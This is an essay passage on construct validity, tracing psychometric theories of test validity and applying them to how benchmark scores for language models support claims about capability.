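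Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variation in test scores is due to the construct, instead of declaring a test valid or invalid. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then perhaps at least 36 percent of the variation is due to creativity. Creativity would therefore account for between 36 and 84 percent. They acknowledged that the lower figure is uncertain, because the test and the task may share something other than creativity.

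The main problem is that psychology has few networks detailed enough to single out one construct. If all we knew about intelligence was that it goes with more general knowledge and less crime, years of schooling would also fit that description, and so might patience or rich parents. Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychometrician, thinks this defeats the account. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, replies that the problem is thin networks, not the idea of using them. That is fair, but psychologists have to work with the networks they have. Cronbach and Meehl themselves conceded that nobody would know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws involving it.

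Suppose a researcher gives X to students in another country, and the correlation with friends' ratings falls to 0.10. Perhaps X doesn't measure anxiety there, or perhaps people there hide their anxiety from friends. A rich network would include other predictions that could decide between these explanations, but a thin one would leave both open.

Changing a measure's purpose is easier on this account, and constructs exist partly to allow it. A counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation that nobody has studied, and can do so only from general knowledge about a construct such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl's best example is a questionnaire that compares young people's interests with those of people in various occupations. College students who scored high for engineering were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. That alone is weak evidence about the score for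 art, since interest in engineering may settle earlier than interest in art. But if researchers followed up thirty such scores and all of them predicted careers as the theory implied, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

### An argument for each use

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service treated validity as a judgement about the meaning of a score and any action based on it. He thought that whether these remain valid for other groups and settings is always a question for research. He kept most of Cronbach and Meehl's kinds of evidence and added the social consequences of using the test.

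One of his examples shows why a test's use matters. If a history test is meant to measure only knowledge of history, difficult wording makes poor readers' scores too low. But if an employer gives the same test to the same people to fill a job that requires both history and reading, the difficult wording is no longer a fault.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this approach into a procedure. Whoever proposes a use of test scores writes out the inferences that lead from a person's answers to a conclusion or decision, and the assumptions behind them. Others can then check whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible.

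Suppose a university offers counselling to every student who scores above 30 on X. The argument might run as follows:

1. The staff added up the answers correctly.
2. A student would get about the same score on another day, or with similar questions.
3. The score reflects how anxious the student is in everyday life.
4. Students above 30 benefit from counselling more than students below it.

The convergent and discriminant evidence supports the third step but gives almost no support to the fourth. Testing the fourth would require comparing students who did and did not get counselling. If an airline then used X to screen trainee pilots, the scoring would be as reliable as before, but applicants would have a reason to hide their anxiety. The third step would now be doubtful, and the fourth would have to be replaced with a claim about who flies safely. Cronbach and Meehl had already listed experiments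 that look for the limits of a test's validity by having people answer the same test under instructions to tell the truth or to impress an employer.

This is the most practical account for someone who wants to reuse a test, because it identifies which steps carry over and which need new evidence. It is less clear that it should be called an account of *validity*. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) objects that it uses one word for two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. Even if a genetic test identified carriers of an incurable disease perfectly, it could still be wrong for insurers to use it. Calling the test less valid for that reason would obscure the fact that the problem is the insurers' decision.

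Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the joint definition in the testing standards of three American professional associations, which treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Her view is more convincing for school tests than for the genetic test. People design a reading test to decide something, such as which children need extra lessons, and that decision determines what the score has to mean. Messick also distinguished the bad consequences of a faulty test from those of an accurate one, which he regarded as problems of social policy. In practice, he thereby conceded much of Cizek's point.

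A more basic objection is that an interpretation can be well supported even when the test measures nothing. *The end of construct validity* (2009) points out that someone could interpret a test's scores as measuring nothing and have excellent evidence for it, which would give that interpretation high validity. By the same reasoning, early chemists' interpretations of their phlogiston measures would have been valid until chemists refuted the theory. It seems more natural to say that the measures never measured phlogiston, because there was none, although chemists once had reasons to think they did.

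Kane's procedure also offers little help in working out what a complex construct is. According to Freiesleben, Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The two accounts then fit together fairly well, since the network explains what anxiety is and Kane's argument connects it to the counselling service.

### A cause behind the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

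Correlations are then only clues to what a test measures. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, higher than any of the correlations for X, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted validation research to study how the attribute produces the score more than how it relates to other attributes. For X, that would mean finding out how anxiety affects what a student remembers and which box the student ticks.

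The account separates whether a test is valid from whether anyone has validated it, as people ordinarily separate whether a belief is true from whether anyone is justified in holding it. A test that nobody has checked may therefore be valid. Kane, by contrast, counts an interpretation as valid only if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence.

The causal account applies to fewer measures than people might expect. Researchers often calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, which makes income a part of status rather than an effect of it. Defenders of the account therefore call such a number an index instead of a measurement, and would probably have to say the same about the consumer price index and many indices of democracy. The account also rules out indirect measures, such as a happiness questionnaire used to measure wellbeing. Some philosophers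 think such a questionnaire could be valid because happiness and wellbeing have causes in common, even if wellbeing has no effect on the answers.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, asks how strong the causal connection between an attribute and test scores must be for the test to be valid. If validity requires that all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, cause variations in the scores, then no psychological test is valid, because mood and motivation always have some effect. If it requires only that some variations in the attribute cause some variations in the scores, then far too many measures are valid. For example, in some economies, differences in intelligence probably cause small differences in income, and income affects how much people travel for pleasure, so a good survey of holidays would be a valid measure of intelligence.

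Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the survey is valid but very poor, because validity is different from overall quality. Larroulet Philippi sees little value in a concept of validity that such a survey satisfies. The distinction has some value, though, because the two faults need different repairs. If X measures anxiety with a lot of random error, adding similar questions will improve it, but if X measures ambition, they will only make it a better measure of ambition. The reply still does not explain why the holiday survey should count as measuring intelligence at all, so the causal condition needs to be stricter than the weak version.

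Under a stricter standard, whether a measure is valid again depends on its purpose. Researchers often assess depression with the Hamilton scale, which has seventeen questions, some of them about sleep. The scale may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than another. But a sleeping pill could lower people's scores without making them any less depressed, so researchers who relied on the scale in a drug trial might mistake the pill for an antidepressant.

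Nor is there always a single ranking from less valid to more valid. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Larroulet Philippi shows that a leading measure of causal strength reduces to

causal strength = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Suppose test A for depression has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 50 percent, while test B has a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 100 percent. Both have a causal strength of 0.5. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, A flags all 100 along with 450 who are not depressed, while B flags 50 of the depressed people and nobody else. A doctor who wants to rule out depression needs A, but one who is considering a treatment with severe side effects needs B.

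A change of population matters even if the test works as before. Only 18 percent of the people whom A flags in this group are depressed. In a clinic where half the patients are depressed, the figure would be 67 percent. Often the test also works differently in the new population. Researchers do not assume that a scale they validated in France is valid in Chile, even in a good translation, just as they would not assume that a mercury thermometer works at −60 °C.

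All three accounts require new evidence when the population changes in ways that might affect the answers. They disagree mainly about purpose, since Messick and Kane hold that a new purpose requires a new argument, while Borsboom and colleagues hold that it does not affect validity. Cartwright's writing is compatible with both views, because her footnote on new measures concerns what they track and her question "Reliable for what?" concerns use.

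### Whose prediction is it?

Karl Popper complained that followers of Freud and of Alfred Adler could explain any behavior. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue.

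Cartwright adapts this worry in another footnote to *Why Trust Science?*. Marxists or Freudians may say that their theory implies something that turns out to be true, but if no background work fixes what the theory says, they are probably inferring it themselves, and the theory does not imply it. Popper complained that nothing could count against such theories. Cartwright's version concerns where predictions came from, so it also applies to predictions that might have failed.

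The MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, has a scale called Pd that its developers based on hospital patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". In Minnesota, hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as did high-school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible and nurses whose supervisors said they were not afraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl thought any clinician who knew the questionnaire would have guessed these results, and they counted them in favour of the scale. They called the network behind the guesses sketchy, "but far from vacuous".

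These guesses could have been wrong, so the case is better than Popper's. But the clinicians had a feel for the scale that nobody had fully written down. If two of them disagreed about, say, firefighters, there might be no agreed theory to settle it. The successes therefore support the scale as experienced clinicians use it, and an employer who has only the scores cannot claim the same support. A useful check would be to give the written theory to people who have never seen the scale and see whether they derive the same predictions. Cronbach and Meehl required something like this in principle when they said the steps of inference must be explicit and public.

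### What psychologists report about their measures

Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that psychologists had left many tests of constructs unvalidated, or had offered elaborate rationalizations instead of validating them. Later reviews suggest this is still common. In 2017 Jessica Flake, Jolynn Pek and Eric Hehman examined a representative sample of articles from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field. Most of the research relied on scales that combine answers to several questions, and often the only evidence researchers reported for a scale was a statistic called coefficient alpha.

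Alpha shows how consistently people answer the questions on a scale. If a scale has k questions with an average correlation of r between them, and the questions vary about equally, then

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.3 give a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.81, which most psychologists would consider good, and twenty give 0.90. A researcher can therefore raise alpha by adding similar questions, or by asking one question in ten slightly different ways, which narrows what the scale covers. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may *lower* validity. A high alpha also doesn't show what the questions measure, since ten questions about ambition can be as consistent as ten about anxiety.

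Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes went further in 2020 and tested the scales themselves. They used data from more than 144,000 experimental sessions on 15 widely used questionnaires, which contained 26 scales. Judged by internal consistency alone, 88 percent of the scales looked good. Hussey and Hughes also checked whether people got similar scores when they retook a scale, both immediately and after a delay, and whether the answers grouped together as the scale's design implied. They also tested for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the attribute answer in the same way whatever their age or gender. Only one of the 26 scales (4 percent) passed every check. The scales failed most often on the checks that researchers report least often.

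Some of the 96 percent of scales that failed at least one check may still be useful. A scale with an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of six checks would pass them all only about 5 percent of the time. The pass marks are conventions, and some of the checks do not suit every construct. A scale for a temporary mood, for example, should give different results after a delay. A scale could also pass every check and still measure the wrong thing. The failures of invariance are the most worrying for transfer. If equally anxious men and women answer differently, a difference between their average scores may not reflect a difference in anxiety, and a finding from a sample of mostly young women may not hold for older men.

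In 2020, Flake and Eiko Fried described how readers can lose sight of such problems. They used the term "questionable measurement practices" for researchers' decisions that raise doubts about their measures, such as failing to define the construct, changing a scale without explanation, or inventing a scale for a single study. A researcher can drop two questions from a ten-question scale in 45 ways, and if the researcher does not report the change, readers will think that the published evidence for the full scale applies to the shortened one.

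In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack concludes that nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures, and that "without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative". The second claim is too strong. If other researchers can repeat a result obtained with an anxiety scale, and someone later shows that the scale did measure anxiety in people like the original volunteers, the result becomes evidence about anxiety. Until then, Cronbach and Meehl seem right to advise that people may use the scale as a source of suggestions to check by other means, but should not base final decisions on it.

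### Statistics without a theory

More statistical checks might not solve the problem. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argued in 2016 that construct validation is defensible in principle, because it assesses the overall fit between a questionnaire and everything people know about the construct. They objected to how wellbeing researchers practise it, arguing that these researchers avoid theory, concentrate on correlations, and ignore philosophical considerations about what wellbeing is.

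Suppose one questionnaire asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, and another asks how often they felt cheerful last week. Both might have a high alpha and correlate as expected with health, income and friendship. But a woman who has given up hope of an education might report that she is content. Sen would say she lacks something important, while someone who equates wellbeing with satisfaction would say she is doing well, and more correlations of the same kind won't settle who is right.

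Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes construct validity, which belongs to a measure in relation to a construct, from "construct legitimacy", which belongs to the construct itself. A questionnaire could then be a valid measure of life satisfaction whether or not life satisfaction should be called wellbeing. This answers the charge against psychologists who claim only to measure satisfaction, but not against someone who validates a satisfaction questionnaire and then recommends policies to improve wellbeing.

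Unlike Alexandrova and Haybron, Schimmack thinks psychologists have done too little quantitative work, and he wants them to test their measures rigorously against nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended. The two criticisms are compatible, because a correlation tests a measure only if a theory predicts roughly what it should be. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes abandoning the networks and separating two tasks that Cronbach and Meehl combined, validating a test and evaluating the theory of what it measures. Separating them would make it harder to present a questionnaire's good statistical properties as evidence for a theory that nobody has examined.

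Habit is only part of why researchers neglect theory. Borsboom (2006) blamed part of the gap between psychology and the statistics of measurement on a lack of psychological theories strong enough to motivate the statistical models. If that is right, telling researchers to use more theory will achieve little until there is better theory. In the meantime, they can state which construct they mean and look for people whose scores would differ depending on the construct measured. In the wellbeing case, they could compare people who are content because their lives have improved with people who are content because they have stopped hoping for more.

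## From a benchmark score to a claim about capability

Suppose a company announces that its new language model is excellent at mathematical reasoning, because the model scored 90 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 school maths problems. The company has observed only that a grader accepted 900 of the model's answers under one set of test conditions. The claim about reasoning depends on a chain of further inferences, like the ones Kane wanted test users to write out, so it may be false even if the company counted correctly.

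### From test items to a score

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. A problem might ask how many rolls a baker sold in two days if she sold 48 on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. People often treat scores on such problems as evidence about reasoning, but a model can also get the total wrong by misreading the question or making an arithmetic mistake.

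The source of the items matters too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) discuss benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American maths competition. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how well a model handles problems with awkward numbers.

The company also assumes that the model had not already seen the answers. If test items were in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model may have memorized them. Suppose it had memorized 400 of the 1,000 answers and could solve five in six of the other problems. It would score 90 percent on the test but only about 83 percent on new problems of the same difficulty.

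Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably contributed to rising scores on GSM8K, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. The drop could also mean the new problems were harder, which researchers could check by giving both sets to people. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, and a model can benefit from having seen closely related material. A benchmark can also lose value without contamination, because researchers keep the methods that raise its scores and discard the others.

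The prompt, the text a model receives with each item, can also change the score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large study. Only HELM's prompts included a few worked examples. On four benchmarks where a program searched a free-form reply for an exact answer, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. These figures are rough because only three models were in both studies. The likely cause of the lower correlation is that worked examples show a model the expected answer format. Without them, a model may reply "The baker sold 72 rolls" and lose a point that it would have received for "72".

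Tools raise a similar problem. The model in the GSM8K paper used a calculator. If another model takes the test without one and scores five points lower, the calculator may account for the whole gap.

The computing budget, which includes how many attempts a model gets, can even reverse a ranking. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

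1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30 percent chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, A scores 60 percent and B 30 percent. If a problem counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, A still scores 60 percent but B scores about 97 percent. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) calls the single-attempt figure "accuracy" and the figure for many attempts "capability". B's higher score is useful to a pupil only if there is a way to check which of its ten answers is right.

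Graders also make mistakes, which do the most damage when they favour one model. Suppose a grader, perhaps another AI model, accepts 95 percent of correct answers. Model C is right 80 percent of the time, and the grader accepts 10 percent of its wrong answers. Model D is right 70 percent of the time, but its wrong answers are more fluent, and the grader accepts 40 percent of them.

C: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

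D: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785

The weaker model scores slightly higher. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the grader's error depends on which model's answers it is grading.

Finally, averaging discards information about which tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates two ways a model's pass rate can fall. Suppose a model tries each of ten tasks four times. It might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, for a pass rate of 60 percent. Or it might solve six tasks three times each, three tasks twice each, and one never, which also gives 60 percent. In the second case, the model can solve nine of the tasks, but none reliably.

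An average score can also stay nearly the same while scores on individual items change. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark items. The average score typically changed by only about 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual items typically rose or fell by about 6.8 points. The average would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know whether irrelevant text affects a model.

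### From a score to expected performance

The company presumably cares less about these 1,000 problems than about others like them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe this step as using one quantity to estimate another. The empirical error of a model f is its average error on the test set D:

R̂(f) = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here |D| is the number of items, xᵢ is a question, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and yᵢ is the correct answer. The scoring rule ℓ gives the size of the error, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Under that rule, a model that gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong has an empirical error of 0.1.

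The expected error is the average error the model would make over the whole population of items from which the test items came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

E stands for the average over that population, and X and Y are a question and its answer picked at random from it. Nobody can observe this quantity directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify estimating it by the empirical error:

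1. The test data are independent of the model, so developers have not, for example, trained the model on them.
2. The items are independent samples from a single distribution.
3. There are enough items.

Contamination violates the independence of model and data. The sampling assumption fails if, for example, someone wrote 20 templates and produced 50 problems from each by changing the names and numbers. A model that cannot handle one template may then fail all 50 problems made from it, so the benchmark contains much less information than 1,000 separate problems would.

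If the conditions hold, the margin of error is easy to calculate. For a score of 90 percent on 1,000 items, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. If a rival scored 91.5 percent on a different random sample of 1,000 problems, the gap of 1.5 points would be smaller than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 2.5 points. Testing both models on the same problems usually gives a smaller margin.

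The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and some inferences survive a mild violation. But even when all three hold, they support a conclusion only about items from the same population. If the problems came from American textbooks, the estimate is about problems from American textbooks. For anything further, Freiesleben and Zezulka propose the schema

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) and A together must imply I. To conclude that a model can do school maths, for example, the company has to assume that its problems capture the essentials of school maths, that they cover the main topics, and that the scoring rule reflects success. A teacher who marks the working as well as the answer might reject the last assumption, since a grader that checks only for "72"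 doesn't assess how the model got there.

### A good weather score and a bad score for life outcomes

WeatherBench is a benchmark for weather forecasting models. Freiesleben and Zezulka judged that its scores soundly estimate forecasting performance on its own data and that it represents the forecasting task well. But they concluded that nobody can infer a model's usefulness for a particular decision directly from its score.

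The paper's main example is energy planning. Suppose two models forecast the daily output of a solar farm, and each is wrong by 10 megawatts on half of all days and correct on the rest. When they are wrong, one model is always too high and the other always too low. A benchmark that uses mean squared error ranks them equally, because both have an error of 0.5 × 10² = 50. But if a shortage costs the grid operator $1,000 per megawatt and a surplus costs $100, the model that forecasts too high costs the operator an average of $5,000 a day, and the other costs $500.

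The benchmark's conditions also differ from those of many users. WeatherBench uses reanalysis data, a record of past weather processed with physical models, while a working forecaster may have noisier and less complete data. Energy planners need to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast, a leading AI model, does not provide this. WeatherBench also does not record how long a forecast takes to produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard these as limits of current practice that people can often fix, because WeatherBench lets users write their own scoring rules. A grid operator could score the two solar forecasts by cost instead of squared error.

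The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 raises the question of what follows from a *low* score. Sociologists had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. They invited researchers to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The score was

1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the average)

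so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. Of 160 models, the best scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off.

Concluding that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable requires two more assumptions: that the best of the 160 models came close to the best possible model, and that the data included the relevant facts. Both are doubtful. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which makes it hard to learn which ones matter. Other researchers interviewed 40 of the families and found relevant facts that the survey had missed. For example, one pupil had done better than predicted because of strong support from people outside the immediate family. In another study, a model scored 0.53 on the same measure when predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties.

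Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept the weaker conclusion that predictions of individual life outcomes are likely to be poor overall, especially for young people from marginalized groups. They also show that one flaw can ruin some inferences while leaving others intact. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time. That undermines any claim about which team had the best method, but it hardly affects the claim that all of them did badly.

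A language model may score low because it cannot do the task, or because of a problem with the prompt, the tools or the grader.

### From a task to a capability

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim someone wants to make and ask how far it is from what the benchmark measured. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that its mathematical reasoning matches a human expert's.

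The claim about the textbook is fairly modest, and anyone with the textbook can test it. The claim about expert reasoning concerns a construct, so it needs evidence that Olympiad problems cover the important parts of such reasoning and that the scores relate to other measures as they should. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that a larger gap between measurement and claim requires stronger evidence. They also hold that a benchmark can still be useful if it fails to measure the construct in its title. For example, a poor measure of reasoning may still predict performance on textbook questions well.

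This is a sensible way to read old benchmarks, but the size of the gap is a matter of judgement. Reynolds explains why, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that the same observations always fit rival generalizations. The 900 correct answers fit both the claim that the model can reason about quantities and the claim that it can solve problems written in the style of school textbooks. Another thousand textbook problems would not help to decide between these claims, but a few dozen problems with the facts in an unusual order, or with a necessary fact missing, might.

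It is also not obvious what it means for a model to have a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On this view, a failure counts against the capability only if the model was trying, so a model that wrote a poem about rolls because of a confusing prompt has not shown that it cannot add. Model B, which has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem, is not reliable enough to have the capability that a single correct answer might suggest. But a larger system that ran B ten times and could recognize a correct answer might well have it. People who disagree about whether B "can" solve the problems may be talking about different systems.

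The weak point in a claim about capability is the notion of trying. If a company could explain away every failure by saying that its model had not tried, no result could count against its claim. That explanation is credible only with separate evidence, such as the same model solving the same problems when the prompt is clearer.

Freiesleben, writing alone, thinks a capability such as reasoning should get its meaning from a network of expected relations, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for anxiety. Researchers would first build benchmarks for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, and define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the results. They would then check whether the score is related to other capabilities as the theory predicts. If it isn't, they face the Duhem–Quine problem of whether to blame the theory or the benchmarks. Freiesleben would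 usually suspect the benchmarks first, since researchers are only beginning to validate them. This is reasonable, and the failed prediction about tired drivers likewise counted mostly against the phone game because the game was untested.

Researchers can give a model hundreds of tests without tiring it, so they can check far more of the expected relations than psychologists can with human volunteers. But an argument that draws on a well-supported network can still have gaps. Reynolds points out that evidence for each link in a chain need not support the whole chain, because the links may not connect. One study might show that benchmark scores predict how well models without tools solve new textbook problems. Another might show that pupils learn more with a tutoring app built on a model with a calculator. Both studies are about maths, but together they don't imply that pupils would learn more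 from an app built on a higher-scoring model.

### What the makers of benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models to find out how often researchers defend these steps. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for relevant words, which left 2,189. An AI model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered questions about each. When two experts answered the questions for the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

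Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only about 41 percent of all the papers therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. When the definition of "reasoning" is contested, two benchmarks for it may measure different things. Using a contested definition is not necessarily a fault, since somebody has to choose one.

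Many papers chose their items for convenience. About 12 percent took all their items from easily available datasets, and another 27 percent took some of their items from them. Only 17 percent drew any items at random from a defined set of possible tasks. For the rest, it is harder to say which population the expected error refers to. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the other 84 percent, readers could not tell from the reported comparison whether a gap of one or two points was due to chance. Many of the reported gaps may still be real, especially the large ones.

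About 53 percent of the papers presented some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, a generous count that includes arguments that the tasks are realistic. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, so it may not describe the tests that companies now cite in their announcements. The benchmarks without such evidence may still be valid, since, as Borsboom and colleagues insisted, a test can be valid even if nobody has checked it.

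### Benchmarks that share a label

In a 2026 audit of AI benchmarks, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things, and set aside eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order, which psychologists would call convergent evidence, and whether benchmarks in different groups ranked them differently, which they would call discriminant evidence.

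The capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks were often as similar to rankings on knowledge benchmarks as to rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. A single underlying score also predicted a model's results on both kinds nearly as well as two scores did. A large model with good training may be better at everything, so these results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. These rankings give little support for citing a high reasoning score as evidence of reasoning in particular, rather than general quality.

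Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Rankings on different bias benchmarks, for example, were often nearly uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. "Bias" may cover several distinct things, and each benchmark could be measuring one of them well. If so, a company that reports a single bias score is reporting on only one kind of bias.

The rankings also depended on the method of testing. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When the researchers classified formats only by whether an AI graded the answers, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like AI-graded refusal benchmarks.

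The audit's clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. An item might say that a man and a woman both go to the gym and ask which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet according to Desai and colleagues, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, did not have this problem. Its rankings resembled those on other tests of excessive refusal much more than those on any capability benchmark.

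Some audits alter benchmark items slightly and measure how the scores change. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue that software details not visible in the published numbers can produce an audit's conclusion. They applied six checks to their own audit of two models on five safety benchmarks, and none of its results qualified as confirmed. This small case study, which they present as an illustration, does not show how many other audits are unsound, but it suggests that a published audit needs the same scrutiny of prompts and graders as the benchmark it examines.

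### How far the parallel with Cartwright goes

Nobody appears to have applied Cartwright's argument to benchmarks, though Freiesleben comes closest by applying the Duhem–Quine problem to them. What follows is therefore an inference from Cartwright's work and the literature on benchmarks.

The claim that a model can do school maths implies a high score only when combined with assumptions about the items, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the grader. These assumptions play the same role as the definitions of democracy and lists of wars used to test the claim that democracies do not fight each other. If the model scores 90 percent, the result supports the capability claim together with those assumptions. Taking away the calculator, or replacing exact-answer grading with an AI grader, changes the assumptions in a way that could matter. By Cartwright's reasoning, anyone who makes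 such a change has to show that the old support still applies.

Words such as "reasoning" also behave more like "democracy" than like "hydrogen", so two companies' reasoning scores may not support the same claim.

However, Cartwright wrote about principles that cover many cases, while a capability claim concerns one system. The claim is still a generalization, because it covers tasks and users that nobody has tried, but one system is much easier to investigate than the history of war. A company that changes its grader can run the old and new graders on the same 1,000 answers and read the ones that were graded differently. This comparison might take an afternoon, and it is what Cartwright asks for in her footnote. Users can also reuse some of the background work. A school that buys the model with the prompt and calculator used in the benchmark has fewer differences to worry about than one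 that buys the model alone.

The bigger difficulty is that the systems keep changing. A setting includes what people are measuring, so each new model is a new setting. The old model's score of 90 percent is evidence about its successor only as far as the two are alike. More importantly, a claim such as "models scoring above 90 percent can handle most homework questions" is about what the scores mean. It covers many models and is much closer to one of Cartwright's principles. The evidence for it comes from models that researchers have already tested, and a new kind of model may not fit the pattern.

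The evidence is mixed on how often the relationships between benchmark scores change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which a single factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in models' scores in 2023 and 2024. The figure fell to 64 percent after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An analysis of only four benchmarks is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it is a reason not to assume that scores will always be related in the same way. Desai and colleagues, however, found much the same patterns among their models released before October 2024 as among those released after.

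Benchmarks also affect what they measure, which thermometers mostly do not. Once people publish a test and discuss its answers online, that material may end up in the training data of later models. A benchmark can therefore be sound for one generation of models and unsound for the next, even if its items stay the same.

Reynolds argues that an update requires rechecking only the links it affects. For its next model, the company in the example could keep the 1,000 problems, the correct answers and the argument that the problems represent school maths. It would have to run the test again and check whether the problems had entered the new training data. It should also read a sample of the new model's wrong answers to make sure the grader still rejects them.

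## Giving human tests to language models

Language models now take many tests that psychologists and exam boards designed for people. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on the SAT and law school entrance exams alongside the scores of human candidates, and researchers have given models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. The questions and scoring stay the same, but switching from people to models changes the thing being measured far more than replacing one model with the next.

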